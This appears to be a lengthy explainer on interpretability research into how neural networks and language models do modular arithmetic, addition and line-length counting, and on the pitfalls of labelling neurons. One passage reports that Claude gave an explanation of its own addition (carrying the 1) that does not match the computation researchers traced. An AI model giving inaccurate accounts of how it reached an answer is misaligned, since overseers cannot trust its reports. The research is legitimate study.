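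One result seemed to contradict the whole account. Across the network's complete output, the clock formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variation and the pizza formula for only 86 per cent, although the network's attention was fixed. Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, weaker wave in most neurons, with twice the main frequency. It adds a score proportional to

−cos(2πk(a − b) ÷ p) × cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ p)

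which favours the right answer most strongly when a and b are opposite, exactly where the pizza fails. Zhong and colleagues had already found extra circles in the embedding that could make this correction, but thought they contributed little to the final answers. A network can therefore use the pizza procedure and still produce scores that look like the clock's, so the scores alone don't identify the procedure.

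### Multiplication and the order of the numbers

The clock and the pizza are easy to see because researchers look for waves with the numbers lined up in the right order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, June 2026) showed that multiplication had seemed to need a messier method than addition because of how researchers had ordered the numbers. According to Nguyen, earlier work such as *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) had found that networks trained on multiplication used waves of every frequency. Nguyen took the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used and trained it on multiplication modulo 113, leaving out zero.

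The powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which include every number except 0 once, and then they repeat. The *discrete logarithm* of a number is the exponent that produces it. Since 3² = 9, which is 2 modulo 7, the discrete logarithm of 2 is 2.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| One wave over the logarithms | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

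Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms. For 2 × 4 modulo 7, the logarithms are also 2 and 4, which add up to 6. The logarithms start again at 6, so 6 is equivalent to 0, the logarithm of 1. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, because 8 is 1 modulo 7.

The last row of the table shows a simple wave that completes one cycle as the logarithm increases. Its values jump up and down in counting order. If we sort the numbers by their logarithms (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5), the values become 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, which is a smooth cycle. With 112 numbers, the reordering is much more thorough, and a single wave can look like a mixture of all frequencies in counting order.

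Nguyen analysed the same trained network with the numbers in each order. The sparsity measure in this table, the Gini coefficient, is 0 when every frequency in the embedding is equally strong and approaches 1 when a single frequency dominates:

| | Counting order | Order of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity of the embedding | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Frequencies that stand out | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
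| Average share of a neuron's energy at its strongest frequency | 5% | 93% |

The network's weights were the same in both columns. The only difference was the basis, which is the set of waves Nguyen used to write out the internal vectors. In the second basis, the network appears to apply the clock algorithm to logarithms.

Part of what looked like noise was a property that number theorists have studied for centuries, namely whether a number is a perfect square modulo 113. The wave at frequency 56, one of the four frequencies, is 1 when a number's logarithm is even and −1 when it is odd, and the numbers with even logarithms are the perfect squares.

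Nguyen's evidence is weaker than Nanda and colleagues' in one respect, because it consists of patterns in the embedding and neurons, with no ablations. The pattern appeared for ten different primes and, modulo 113, in about 80 per cent of training runs. There is also a good reason to expect it. Without zero, the multiplication table modulo 113 is the addition table modulo 112 with the numbers renamed. The network receives arbitrary symbols with random embeddings, so the names can't affect what it learns, and networks must find any given method equally often for both tasks. If multiplication looks much more complicated, that must be because of how people label the numbers.

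Finding energy at every frequency shows that a network's computation isn't simple in the frequency basis. The computation could still be simple when described another way, so this finding alone doesn't show that it is illegible.

A neuron can also look simple when it isn't, because someone free to choose the order could sort any single neuron's values into a smooth curve. Nguyen's result avoids this problem because arithmetic fixes the order in advance, apart from the choice of generator, and the same order made 496 neurons simple.

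A convenient ordering of the inputs may not always exist. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, studied the main directions in which a network's weights moved during training, and measured which inputs each direction affected. For addition modulo 97, the effects followed a single wave when the inputs were in counting order. For multiplication, they followed one only when the inputs were ordered by their logarithms. For x² + y², no single wave fit the effects in any simple basis, and combinations of waves from the two orders explained just 16 per cent of the variation. This task mixes addition with multiplication, since x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy, and the two operations call for different orders. When Xu trained one network on sums, products and x² + y² together, the directions for x² + y² became more like those for addition. This suggests the network reused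 part of one solution in another, but most of its method for x² + y² is still unexplained.

### How networks combine permutations

Researchers can also agree about the data but disagree about what it shows because they chose different bases. Two groups studied the same kind of one-layer network, trained to combine permutations of five items, and described its method differently. A permutation is a rearrangement, such as a shuffle of five cards. Five items have 120 permutations, and the network must output the single permutation that has the same effect as two applied in a row. The order of the two matters, unlike the order of numbers in addition.

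In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A *representation* assigns a matrix to every shuffle, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The network's main representation of the five-card shuffles uses 4 × 4 matrices. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs and multiplies them. For each possible answer, it then multiplies the product by the inverse of that answer's matrix and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is the answer's score, and it is largest for the right answer. The clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations of a circle. Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier publication that described the general procedure.

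Their evidence resembled that for the clock. Two representations, the one with 4 × 4 matrices and another that records only whether a shuffle is odd or even, accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the output scores. Keeping only that part of the scores lowered the loss on new inputs by 70 per cent. Networks from different training runs used different representations, so the researchers concluded that networks share a general method but not its details.

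Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in the trivial odd-or-even case. They noticed that most neurons took only a few distinct input values, each corresponding to a *coset*. In the simplest case, a coset is the set of all shuffles that move a particular card to a particular place.

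One of their example neurons helps to test whether two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. The neuron assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to places 1 to 5, where the card could be after the first shuffle. If the first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to place 2, that shuffle contributes −2. If the second shuffle then moves the card in place 2 to place 1, it contributes +2 and the total is zero. If it instead moves the card in place 4 to place 1, it contributes −2 and the total is −4. The total is zero only when the second shuffle fills place 1 from the place where the first shuffle left the card.

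A ReLU outputs zero for both zero and negative totals, so the network needs a second neuron with the opposite signs to tell −4 from 0. Twenty-five such tests, one for each card and place, are enough to identify any of the 120 permutations. The network also uses some smaller and less obvious families of shuffles in the same way.

This account led to the surprising prediction that replacing ReLU with the absolute value would help, because one neuron could then test for zero where ReLU needs two. Across 128 networks, the replacement raised accuracy to 100 per cent and reduced the loss to a tiny fraction of its original value. Reversing the signs of both shuffles' contributions had no effect, but reversing only one reduced accuracy to zero.

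Stander and colleagues argue that their account explains nearly all the earlier evidence and that matrix multiplication doesn't explain their own evidence. But the two accounts are closely related, because the tests for one card and one place are built from the same 16 functions of a permutation that fill the 4 × 4 matrices, apart from a constant. Analysing a network in terms of representations would therefore make it look as if it had stored the matrices, even if it used only these tests. Ablating those 16 dimensions would damage the network on either account, so it can't distinguish between them.

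Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The network learns a small set of points, and the matrix for each permutation rearranges them. For shuffles of four cards, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron compares a number from one input with a number from the other, and outputs zero when they are equal. On this account, the network does use the matrices to rearrange the points, but it doesn't need to multiply two of them in full.

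Like Yip and colleagues, Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by seeing what they could prove with it. For 45 per cent of their five-card networks, they proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent in a third of the time needed to run every input. For the other 55 per cent, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof method is too crude. Neither of the earlier explanations gave a useful guarantee on its own.

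### One template for several procedures

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that the clock, the pizza and the coset method are versions of one procedure. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. Because 91 = 7 × 13, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number is in both cosets.

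A prime modulus can't be split in this way, but waves can do something similar. Suppose the answer is 1 modulo 7. A wave of frequency 1 that peaks at 1 is positive for 0, 1 and 2. A wave of frequency 2 with the same peak is positive for 1, 4 and 5. Only 1 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets *approximate cosets*, and prove that any first-layer neuron that follows such a wave is active only on one of them.

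They also predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and this held across many moduli in clock, pizza and simpler networks. When they replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of one to four layers, accuracy usually stayed the same. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime and so allows exact cosets, all the network types favoured frequencies that produce them.

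The proposal explains why so many different networks look alike, but it does so by leaving out how they combine the two numbers, which is what distinguishes the clock from the pizza. Anyone who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong still needs to know which of the two it uses. The extension to other tasks is a conjecture based on modular addition and on Stander and colleagues' work with permutations, and the researchers tested nothing in between. They also don't know why one-layer networks without trained embeddings use every frequency, when adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful.

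### How much depends on known mathematics

None of these procedures computes a low-level statistic, because the inputs are arbitrary symbols with no average brightness or fine texture to measure. The results do suggest that people can understand an unfamiliar method. Nobody would choose to add two numbers by estimating an area with a hundred rectangles, but a student who knows trigonometry can follow each step.

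However, the researchers already knew the correct answer to every question, and they knew from the mathematics of these tasks to look for waves, matrices and cosets. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) even calculated part of a network's solution before training it. For permutations of five items, they used the multiplication table to find two small sets of directions. Each has 16 of the 120 dimensions and would be enough for the task. Ordinary networks typically ended up with about 90 per cent of their embedding in one of these sets. Restricting networks to one set from the start cut the typical time to learn the general rule from 64,050 steps to 150. When the networks' input showed only whether each permutation was odd or even, the highest accuracy possible in theory was 1 in 60, and no network exceeded it. The calculation predicts where the solution lies, but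 not which procedure the network uses there.

The same mathematics can apply to image generators. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained one on handwritten letters that stood for the numbers 0 to 22. Given pictures of two letters, it had to draw the letter for their sum. They found that it contained circles and the products of sines and cosines that the clock requires. But the task was still modular addition, and they leave open whether anything similar happens elsewhere. Larger models may contain related structures, such as the helix on which some language models place numbers, but there is rarely a complete table of correct answers for their tasks.

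Even with these advantages, two careful groups described the same small network differently, and researchers misread how networks multiply because they had put the numbers in counting order. Nguyen knew to try logarithms because mathematicians had long known that logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If a network used an equally simple procedure to recognise dogs or complete sentences, that procedure might look like noise in every basis researchers thought to try.

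## How language models add and count

Large language models contain billions of weights, most of them unrelated to arithmetic, so their methods for adding are harder to isolate than those of a small network trained only to add. But there are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, so researchers can test a model on all of them. Counting characters also has known answers, and language models learn to do it from ordinary text.

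### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which got between 77 and 98 per cent of these sums right. Each model reads a number below 100 as a single token. In GPT-J, the internal vectors for these tokens shifted steadily in one direction as the number grew, and also repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore approximated the vector for a number a with a line and four circles:

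h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The brackets contain nine values, one for the line and two for each circle. C is a fitted matrix that turns them into a full internal vector. A line and one circle make a helix, the shape of a corkscrew, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalised helix.

The number 36 is at 0° on the circle of period 2, as all even numbers are, at 72° on the circle of period 5, at 216° on the circle of period 10 and at 129.6° on the circle of period 100. The number 46 differs from 36 only on the circle of period 100 and on the line. The periods suit decimal numbers, since the circle of period 10 gives the last digit and the circle of period 100 gives the approximate size. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose 100 partly because people count in tens, so the formula partly reflects their own expectations.

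The researchers also tested a simpler alternative to circles, in which numbers lie along a line. They found a line that fitted GPT-J's number vectors almost perfectly (R² = 0.997), but adding positions along it gave the right answer for less than 20 per cent of sums up to 100. GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent of the time. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that a tiny error can change the answer, whereas on the circle of period 10 they are 36° apart.

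### Testing the helix

A good fit doesn't show that a model uses the helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark used activation patching. For 36 + 59, the test could go as follows:

1. Run the model on 36 + 59 and save its internal vector for 36.
2. Run it on a different sum, such as 20 + 59.
3. Replace the vector for 20 with the helix's approximation of the vector for 36.
4. Measure how much the model's score for 95 rises.

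They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of sums and compared the helix with several alternatives. One was to insert the complete saved vector. Another used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, and kept the first nine. They also tried the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table shows each method's best result in any layer of GPT-J, as a percentage of the complete vector's best result. A figure above 100 means that the approximation had a larger effect than the saved vector:

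| Task | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the complete vector raised the right answer's score by 8.34, the helix by 7.21 and PCA by 6.13. PCA keeps whatever varies most, including information that addition may not need, so the helix seems to have captured more of what matters for addition. But the helix did worse than PCA on division, multiplication and the equation task, so the vectors must contain other information that those tasks use.

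A formula with nine terms might be flexible enough to fit anything. To check, the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting the helix, and the shuffled version had no useful effect when they patched it in. The unshuffled helix also worked on numbers they had left out of the fit. Removing the helix's directions from GPT-J's vectors damaged addition about as much as removing the vectors entirely.

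These tests matter because repeating patterns alone are weak evidence. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined. The same waves appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. But a linear probe predicted a number's last digit no better than chance from the LSTM's embeddings, though it did well with the transformer's.

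Their proof gives an example of how this can happen, representing each number as its last digit plus B times its number of tens. If B is 0.01, all the numbers ending in 7 are close together. If B is 3, both 7 and 14 become 7, so nobody can recover the last digit, although the wave of period 10 is just as strong. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies, the waves remained but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. A pattern that looks like arithmetic can therefore come from how often each number appears in the text.

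### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add with the clock procedure that small networks use for modular addition. In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last token of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for a + b, and later layers convert it into scores for the possible answers. In patching tests at some layers, the nine-term helix for a + b approximated the last token's vector better than 27 PCA directions did.

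The researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect that it uses trigonometric identities, as the clock procedure does, but the pizza procedure could also turn two circular inputs into a circular output. The evidence is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, where the helix for a + b had less effect. The researchers suggest that Llama also uses other methods.

GPT-J's mistakes fit the idea that it handles different scales separately. When it answered a sum with a wrong number, more than 70 per cent of those answers were off by exactly 10. An answer of 85 instead of 95 is right on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, and wrong only on the largest circle and the line. Failing to carry a 1 does not seem to explain these mistakes, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

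### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They looked at individual neurons and argued that language models combine many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than following a general algorithm or memorising every sum.

When Llama3-8B computed 226 − 68, one neuron was active because the answer lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of all the answers in that range. Other neurons respond when, for example, the first number is even or the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by some number. No single neuron is enough to find 158, but each raises the score of 158 a little, and together they can raise it above the alternatives.

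Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5 per cent, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. They counted a neuron as following one of their rules if the sums that most activated it overlapped by at least 60 per cent with the sums the rule covered. By this standard, 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule.

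They then switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. On sums to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by 29 points on average, from about 95 per cent, and by less on other sums. In a second test, they worked out which rules applied to each sum and removed neurons that followed those rules. This did much more damage than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply, so the rules help to predict which neurons a sum depends on.

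But the rules describe the neurons only roughly. A neuron can match a rule even if many of the sums that activate it most strongly fall outside that rule. Nikankin and colleagues also wrote the list of rules themselves, after looking at activity patterns, and they acknowledge that this forces human ideas onto the model. They could find no clear pattern in the 9 per cent of neurons that matched no rule. Those neurons might do something that people would find strange, or respond to several ordinary things at once.

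### One mechanism or two?

The two accounts could describe the same neurons. A neuron that receives a wave of period 2 and is active only above some threshold will respond to even numbers, as if it followed a rule about them. A neuron that receives a slow wave will respond to numbers in a certain range. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important addition neurons as combinations of waves, and these approximations preserved about 75 per cent of the performance obtained with the real inputs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that some heuristics may use waves, but think waves are only part of the explanation.

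The closest test so far was on Llama-3.1-8B, the model where the evidence for the clock was weakest. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as "what month is six months after August?" and wasn't designed to settle this dispute. It found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total, that perform much of the addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. Removing the layer's other neurons instead reduced it to 86 per cent.

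Each neuron's activity repeats with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. When the question is about hours, for example, one neuron multiplies two signals. The first is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Nikankin and colleagues describe rules of this kind, but the neuron's output is an arrow on the circle of period 5. Other neurons with the same period add their own arrows, and the total points to the answer's position on the circle. For 18 + 4, it points to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5.

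At least for these neurons, the heuristics describe when a neuron is active and the circles describe what it contributes. The evidence is too limited to extend this to all of the model's arithmetic, because Feucht and colleagues studied only addition in one layer and probably missed some neurons with long periods, while Nikankin and colleagues studied thousands of neurons and all four operations. On ordinary sums, all 28 neurons also mixed the two numbers in both of their signals, so their rules are harder to separate than in the example with hours.

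### Adding months in base 10

Feucht and colleagues also found that a circular representation can show what a vector tracks without showing how the model does arithmetic. Llama arranges the months in a circle, but it doesn't add six months to August by moving halfway around. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers took the part of the vector that contains the result of a question about months and copied it into an ordinary sum, the model usually answered with the total before conversion, such as 14, though sometimes it answered 114.

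This addition circuit is general in the sense that months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers share it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls it reliable as well as general, but Llama answered only 36.3 per cent of questions correctly when Todd, Haklay and colleagues asked it about offsets of up to 95 months in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). Some of these failures may come from the conversion rather than the addition, because Feucht and colleagues could often recover the right total from questions that the model had answered wrongly.

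Todd and colleagues trained Llama to place the months and offsets more exactly on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 20. They never trained it on the answers, yet its accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent, about the same as after ordinary training. But copying only the improved circles into the original model raised accuracy by one point, to 37.3 per cent, so the training must also have changed something else that improved accuracy.

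### What Claude does and what it reports

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to split addition into parts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model's features contributed to its answer to 36 + 59. One path estimated the size of the total, and another computed the last digit from 6 and 9. If the first path narrows the total to between 88 and 97, and the second determines that it ends in 5, the answer must be 95.

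Claude's method resembles both of the accounts above. The estimate and the last digit are simple rules, and they also correspond to positions on a large circle and a small one. This doesn't prove that Claude uses a helix for addition, because Lindsey and colleagues traced separate features.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it said it had added the 6 and the 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. It had probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned to do addition separately. Its description is therefore poor evidence of how it computes the sum, even though that computation is simple enough to explain in two sentences.

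### Counting the characters in a line

Many documents have a fixed line width, and a model that predicts the next token has to know when a line is full. This is hard because the model receives tokens, and the input doesn't state how long each one is. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out most of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of their examples, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current line has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, counting a space and a full stop, so the model should start a new line.

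The model first estimates how many characters the line contains so far. Its embeddings contain information about each token's length. Several attention heads in the first layer estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, assuming an average of about four characters per token, and adjust the result if the tokens are longer or shorter than that. If a line has ten tokens, the starting estimate is 40, and slightly long tokens might raise it to 42. Heads in the second layer refine the result. An engineer would add up the token lengths instead, but the model's method is also easy to follow.

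Ten features represent the character count, and each is active over a range of counts. One is active at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at roughly 45 to 65. The ranges overlap and widen as the count increases. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the model's internal vectors for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variation. The ten features lie along this curve, much as the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 lie around a loop, so the features and the curve describe the same representation in two ways.

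Because the curve bends through six dimensions, it keeps neighbouring counts apart without long vectors. If the counts lay along a straight line, the model would have to pack 150 values close together or make some vectors very long.

### Comparing the count with the line width

A second curve represents the width of the previous lines, which the model stores at the line breaks. Certain attention heads compute how much room is left by rotating one curve against the other. A simplified version with flat circles shows why this works. Each count and each width is placed at an angle of 2° per character, so a count of 42 is at 84° and a width of 50 is at 100°. An attention head responds most when two directions match, so without any rotation it would respond most at a count of 50, when the line is already full. If it first turns the counts by 16°, it responds most at 42, eight characters before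 the end. With the same rotation, it responds most at 72 when the width is 80.

Multiplying two positions on a straight line would not give such a warning, because the product would just keep growing as the count increased.

Claude uses several of these heads, each with a different rotation. One head's output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so that head alone can't distinguish them. The other heads' outputs vary most at different distances, so the combined output distinguishes distances across the whole range.

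In the last step, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the next word. It represents these two numbers along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. For "aluminum", the line has 8 characters left and 10 are required, so the difference of −2 falls on the new-line side of the boundary. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a boundary to average vectors, and it predicted real line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. Some errors come from the model's uncertainty about which word comes next.

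The researchers tested this account by changing the vectors. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count greatly affected the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average vector for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. They also disrupted the count by inserting "@@" into the text. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended to this string, which marks a place where a line count might start in files that record changes to computer code. Most other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

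### Looking for the wrong quantity

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with probes and patching, but made little progress. They later realised that they had been probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They hadn't known to separate the two, or expected the width to appear only at line breaks. They learned what to look for from the features found by a method related to sparse autoencoders.

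A linear regression predicted the count from the model's vectors with an R² of 0.985. It worked because the twisting curve also moves steadily in one direction. But the regression doesn't show the curve's bends, which the model also uses, so this result alone could have misled researchers into thinking that the count lies along a line.

The features alone weren't enough either. Dozens of them seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading text that activated them didn't reveal how they differed. Their roles became clear only when the researchers tested them on text they had wrapped to known widths.

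### Counting in open models

Three studies from 2026 looked for similar representations in models that anyone can download. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* examined several model families and found curves ordered by position in most of them. The signal was weakest in GPT-2, whose largest version predicted line breaks correctly 19.7 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for the smaller Pythia-410M. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more than size here, perhaps because some models were trained on more text with fixed line widths.

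The details differed from Claude's. The count was easiest to read from the third layer or later. In most models, three dimensions captured at least 94 per cent of the variation in the average vectors, about as much as six dimensions did in Claude. Differences between the tests might partly explain this. T-Tech wrapped all its text to 150 characters, while Gurnee and colleagues used many widths. When every line is about equally long, it is hard to tell whether a vector tracks the characters so far or the characters remaining. T-Tech's probes also can't show whether a model uses the count.

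T-Tech compared position-tracking features with the descriptions an automatic labelling system had given them. The descriptions often sounded plausible but missed the role of position. For example, one feature in Llama was most active about 62 characters into a line. This pattern is easy to see in a graph of the feature's activity against position but hard to notice in a list of text excerpts.

Todd and colleagues provide the causal evidence that T-Tech lacked. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a helix that represents the character count in three dimensions of the fifth layer. Removing those dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. Training the model to make the helix more regular, without training it on line breaks, reduced its average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. As with the months, copying only the improved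 helix into the original model barely helped, reducing the error to 12.9, so the helix isn't the whole mechanism.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct also compares two curves. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked it to write sentences of a given length that ended in a certain word. Three attention heads in one layer tracked how close the sentence was to its target length. They then gave the model several random strings of equal length. The model stored that length at the end of each string. When they replaced the vectors there with vectors from shorter strings, the model predicted that the next string would be shorter too.

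As in Claude, the target length and the current position lay on two curves, aligned so that the match was usually strongest when the position was near the target. The same heads were active near the end of tweets, DNA sequences and cells in text tables. Dunefsky and colleagues selected these examples from a larger set because they were interesting, and didn't test whether the model needed the heads in each case. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the study of Claude, so this replication is useful but not fully independent.

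### Neurons that adjust for word frequency

Some neurons use a simpler statistic, the overall frequency of each token. The experiments on n-grams showed that models rely on these frequencies early in training, but didn't identify which parts of a trained model use them. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M that raise or lower every token's score according to the logarithm of its frequency.

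Suppose three tokens have frequencies of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Their base-10 logarithms are −1, −2 and −3. Subtracting the average gives the pattern (1, 0, −1), which Stolfo and colleagues call the token frequency direction. If the tokens' scores are (2, 2, 2), a neuron that adds half this pattern changes them to (2.5, 2, 1.5), favouring the common token over the rare one.

To test whether a neuron works in this way, the researchers removed it by fixing its activity at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated the test while holding the scores constant along the frequency direction. In the example, removing the neuron would return the scores to (2, 2, 2), but restoring the frequency component would bring them back to (2.5, 2, 1.5), so the removal would have no effect. For five selected neurons in Pythia, this correction substantially reduced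 the effect of removal, so much of their influence on the output comes from changing the frequency component. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and a larger Pythia model.

When one of the five neurons becomes more active, the model's predictions move closer to the overall token frequencies, even though the neuron lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. The researchers suggest that the model would otherwise predict common tokens more often than their frequencies justify, and that the neuron corrects for this. Michaelov and colleagues found a similar excess when they compared models' predictions with five-word counts.

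These neurons are probably the clearest example of a trained language model tracking statistics. An engineer could easily have designed them. The researchers could calculate the frequencies exactly because Pythia's training text is public. However, they tested only how the neurons affect the output, so the test doesn't show what activates them.

Stolfo and colleagues also studied *entropy neurons*, which make a model less confident. An engineer would do this by dividing all the scores by the same number. These neurons instead lengthen the model's internal vector by adding to it in directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores. When the model then rescales the vector to a standard size, everything else in it shrinks. For example, the vector (3, 4, 0) has a length of 5, and dividing by its length gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a neuron adds 12 in the unused third direction, the length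 becomes 13 and the first two values shrink to about 0.23 and 0.31. The second value is still larger than the first, but by less, so the model would make the same prediction with less confidence.

In GPT-2 Small, one such neuron became more active when the model was reading a passage for the second time and could predict it easily. Holding the neuron at its earlier average made the model more confident, reducing the entropy of its predictions by up to 70 per cent. Standard methods that measure only a neuron's direct effect on the scores would have missed this effect.

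## Checking a label given to an internal vector

A label can sound plausible and still be wrong, like the descriptions of Llama's features that left out position. Most labels start from a list of inputs that activate a vector strongly, or something similar. These inputs usually share several properties, and the vector might track any of them.

### Grass or greenness?

Take an invented case. A researcher finds a direction in an image network that is strong for photographs of lawns, and labels it "grass". A colleague suspects that it only tracks how green the picture is. They collect photographs of grass and walls in two colours and find these mean activations:

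| | Green | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 8 | 2 |
| Wall | 7 | 1 |

Changing the colour from brown to green raises the activation by 6, both for grass (8 − 2) and for walls (7 − 1). Changing a wall to grass raises it by only 1, whatever the colour. Colour therefore accounts for 97 per cent of the variation among the four means, so "greenness" is a better label than "grass". Even the difference of 1 might be due to texture, since grass has a finer texture than a wall.

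Average effects can be misleading if the properties interact. If the activation were 8 for green grass and 1 for everything else, both average effects would be 3.5, even though the direction would respond only to green grass. In the invented data, colour changes the mean activation by the same amount for grass as for walls, so the means show no interaction.

The colleague had to think of green walls before anyone could test for them. The usual labeling methods use inputs that nobody chose with a rival label in mind.

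### The strongest examples

The simplest method is to run a large collection of inputs through the network and look at the ten or twenty with the highest activations, but the results depend on the collection. Suppose a direction responds to green. In a collection of landscapes, nearly everything green is vegetation, so the top ten would probably be lawns. In a collection of house interiors, they would be painted walls, and another researcher might label the same direction "wall".

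*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) looked at neurons in the last layer of the language model BERT. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with a date and described an event. Among sentences from novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

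Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or direction and which contained random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for randomly chosen neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82 per cent of the sets for randomly chosen directions. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

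Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by noting that BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the ones furthest out in any direction tend to be alike. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so its top sentences come from a different cluster. A coherent top ten is therefore only weak evidence of what the direction represents, though it is good evidence that the network groups similar inputs together.

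Some patterns carried over between collections. Within one collection, about a quarter of the pairs of neurons and words showed a steady trend, with the word becoming more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. In 5.9 per cent of pairs, the trend went the same way in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages, about twice the share expected by chance if the trends in the two collections were unrelated. So some of BERT's directions probably have a meaning that holds in general, though a top ten from one collection can't identify them.

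### Optimised images

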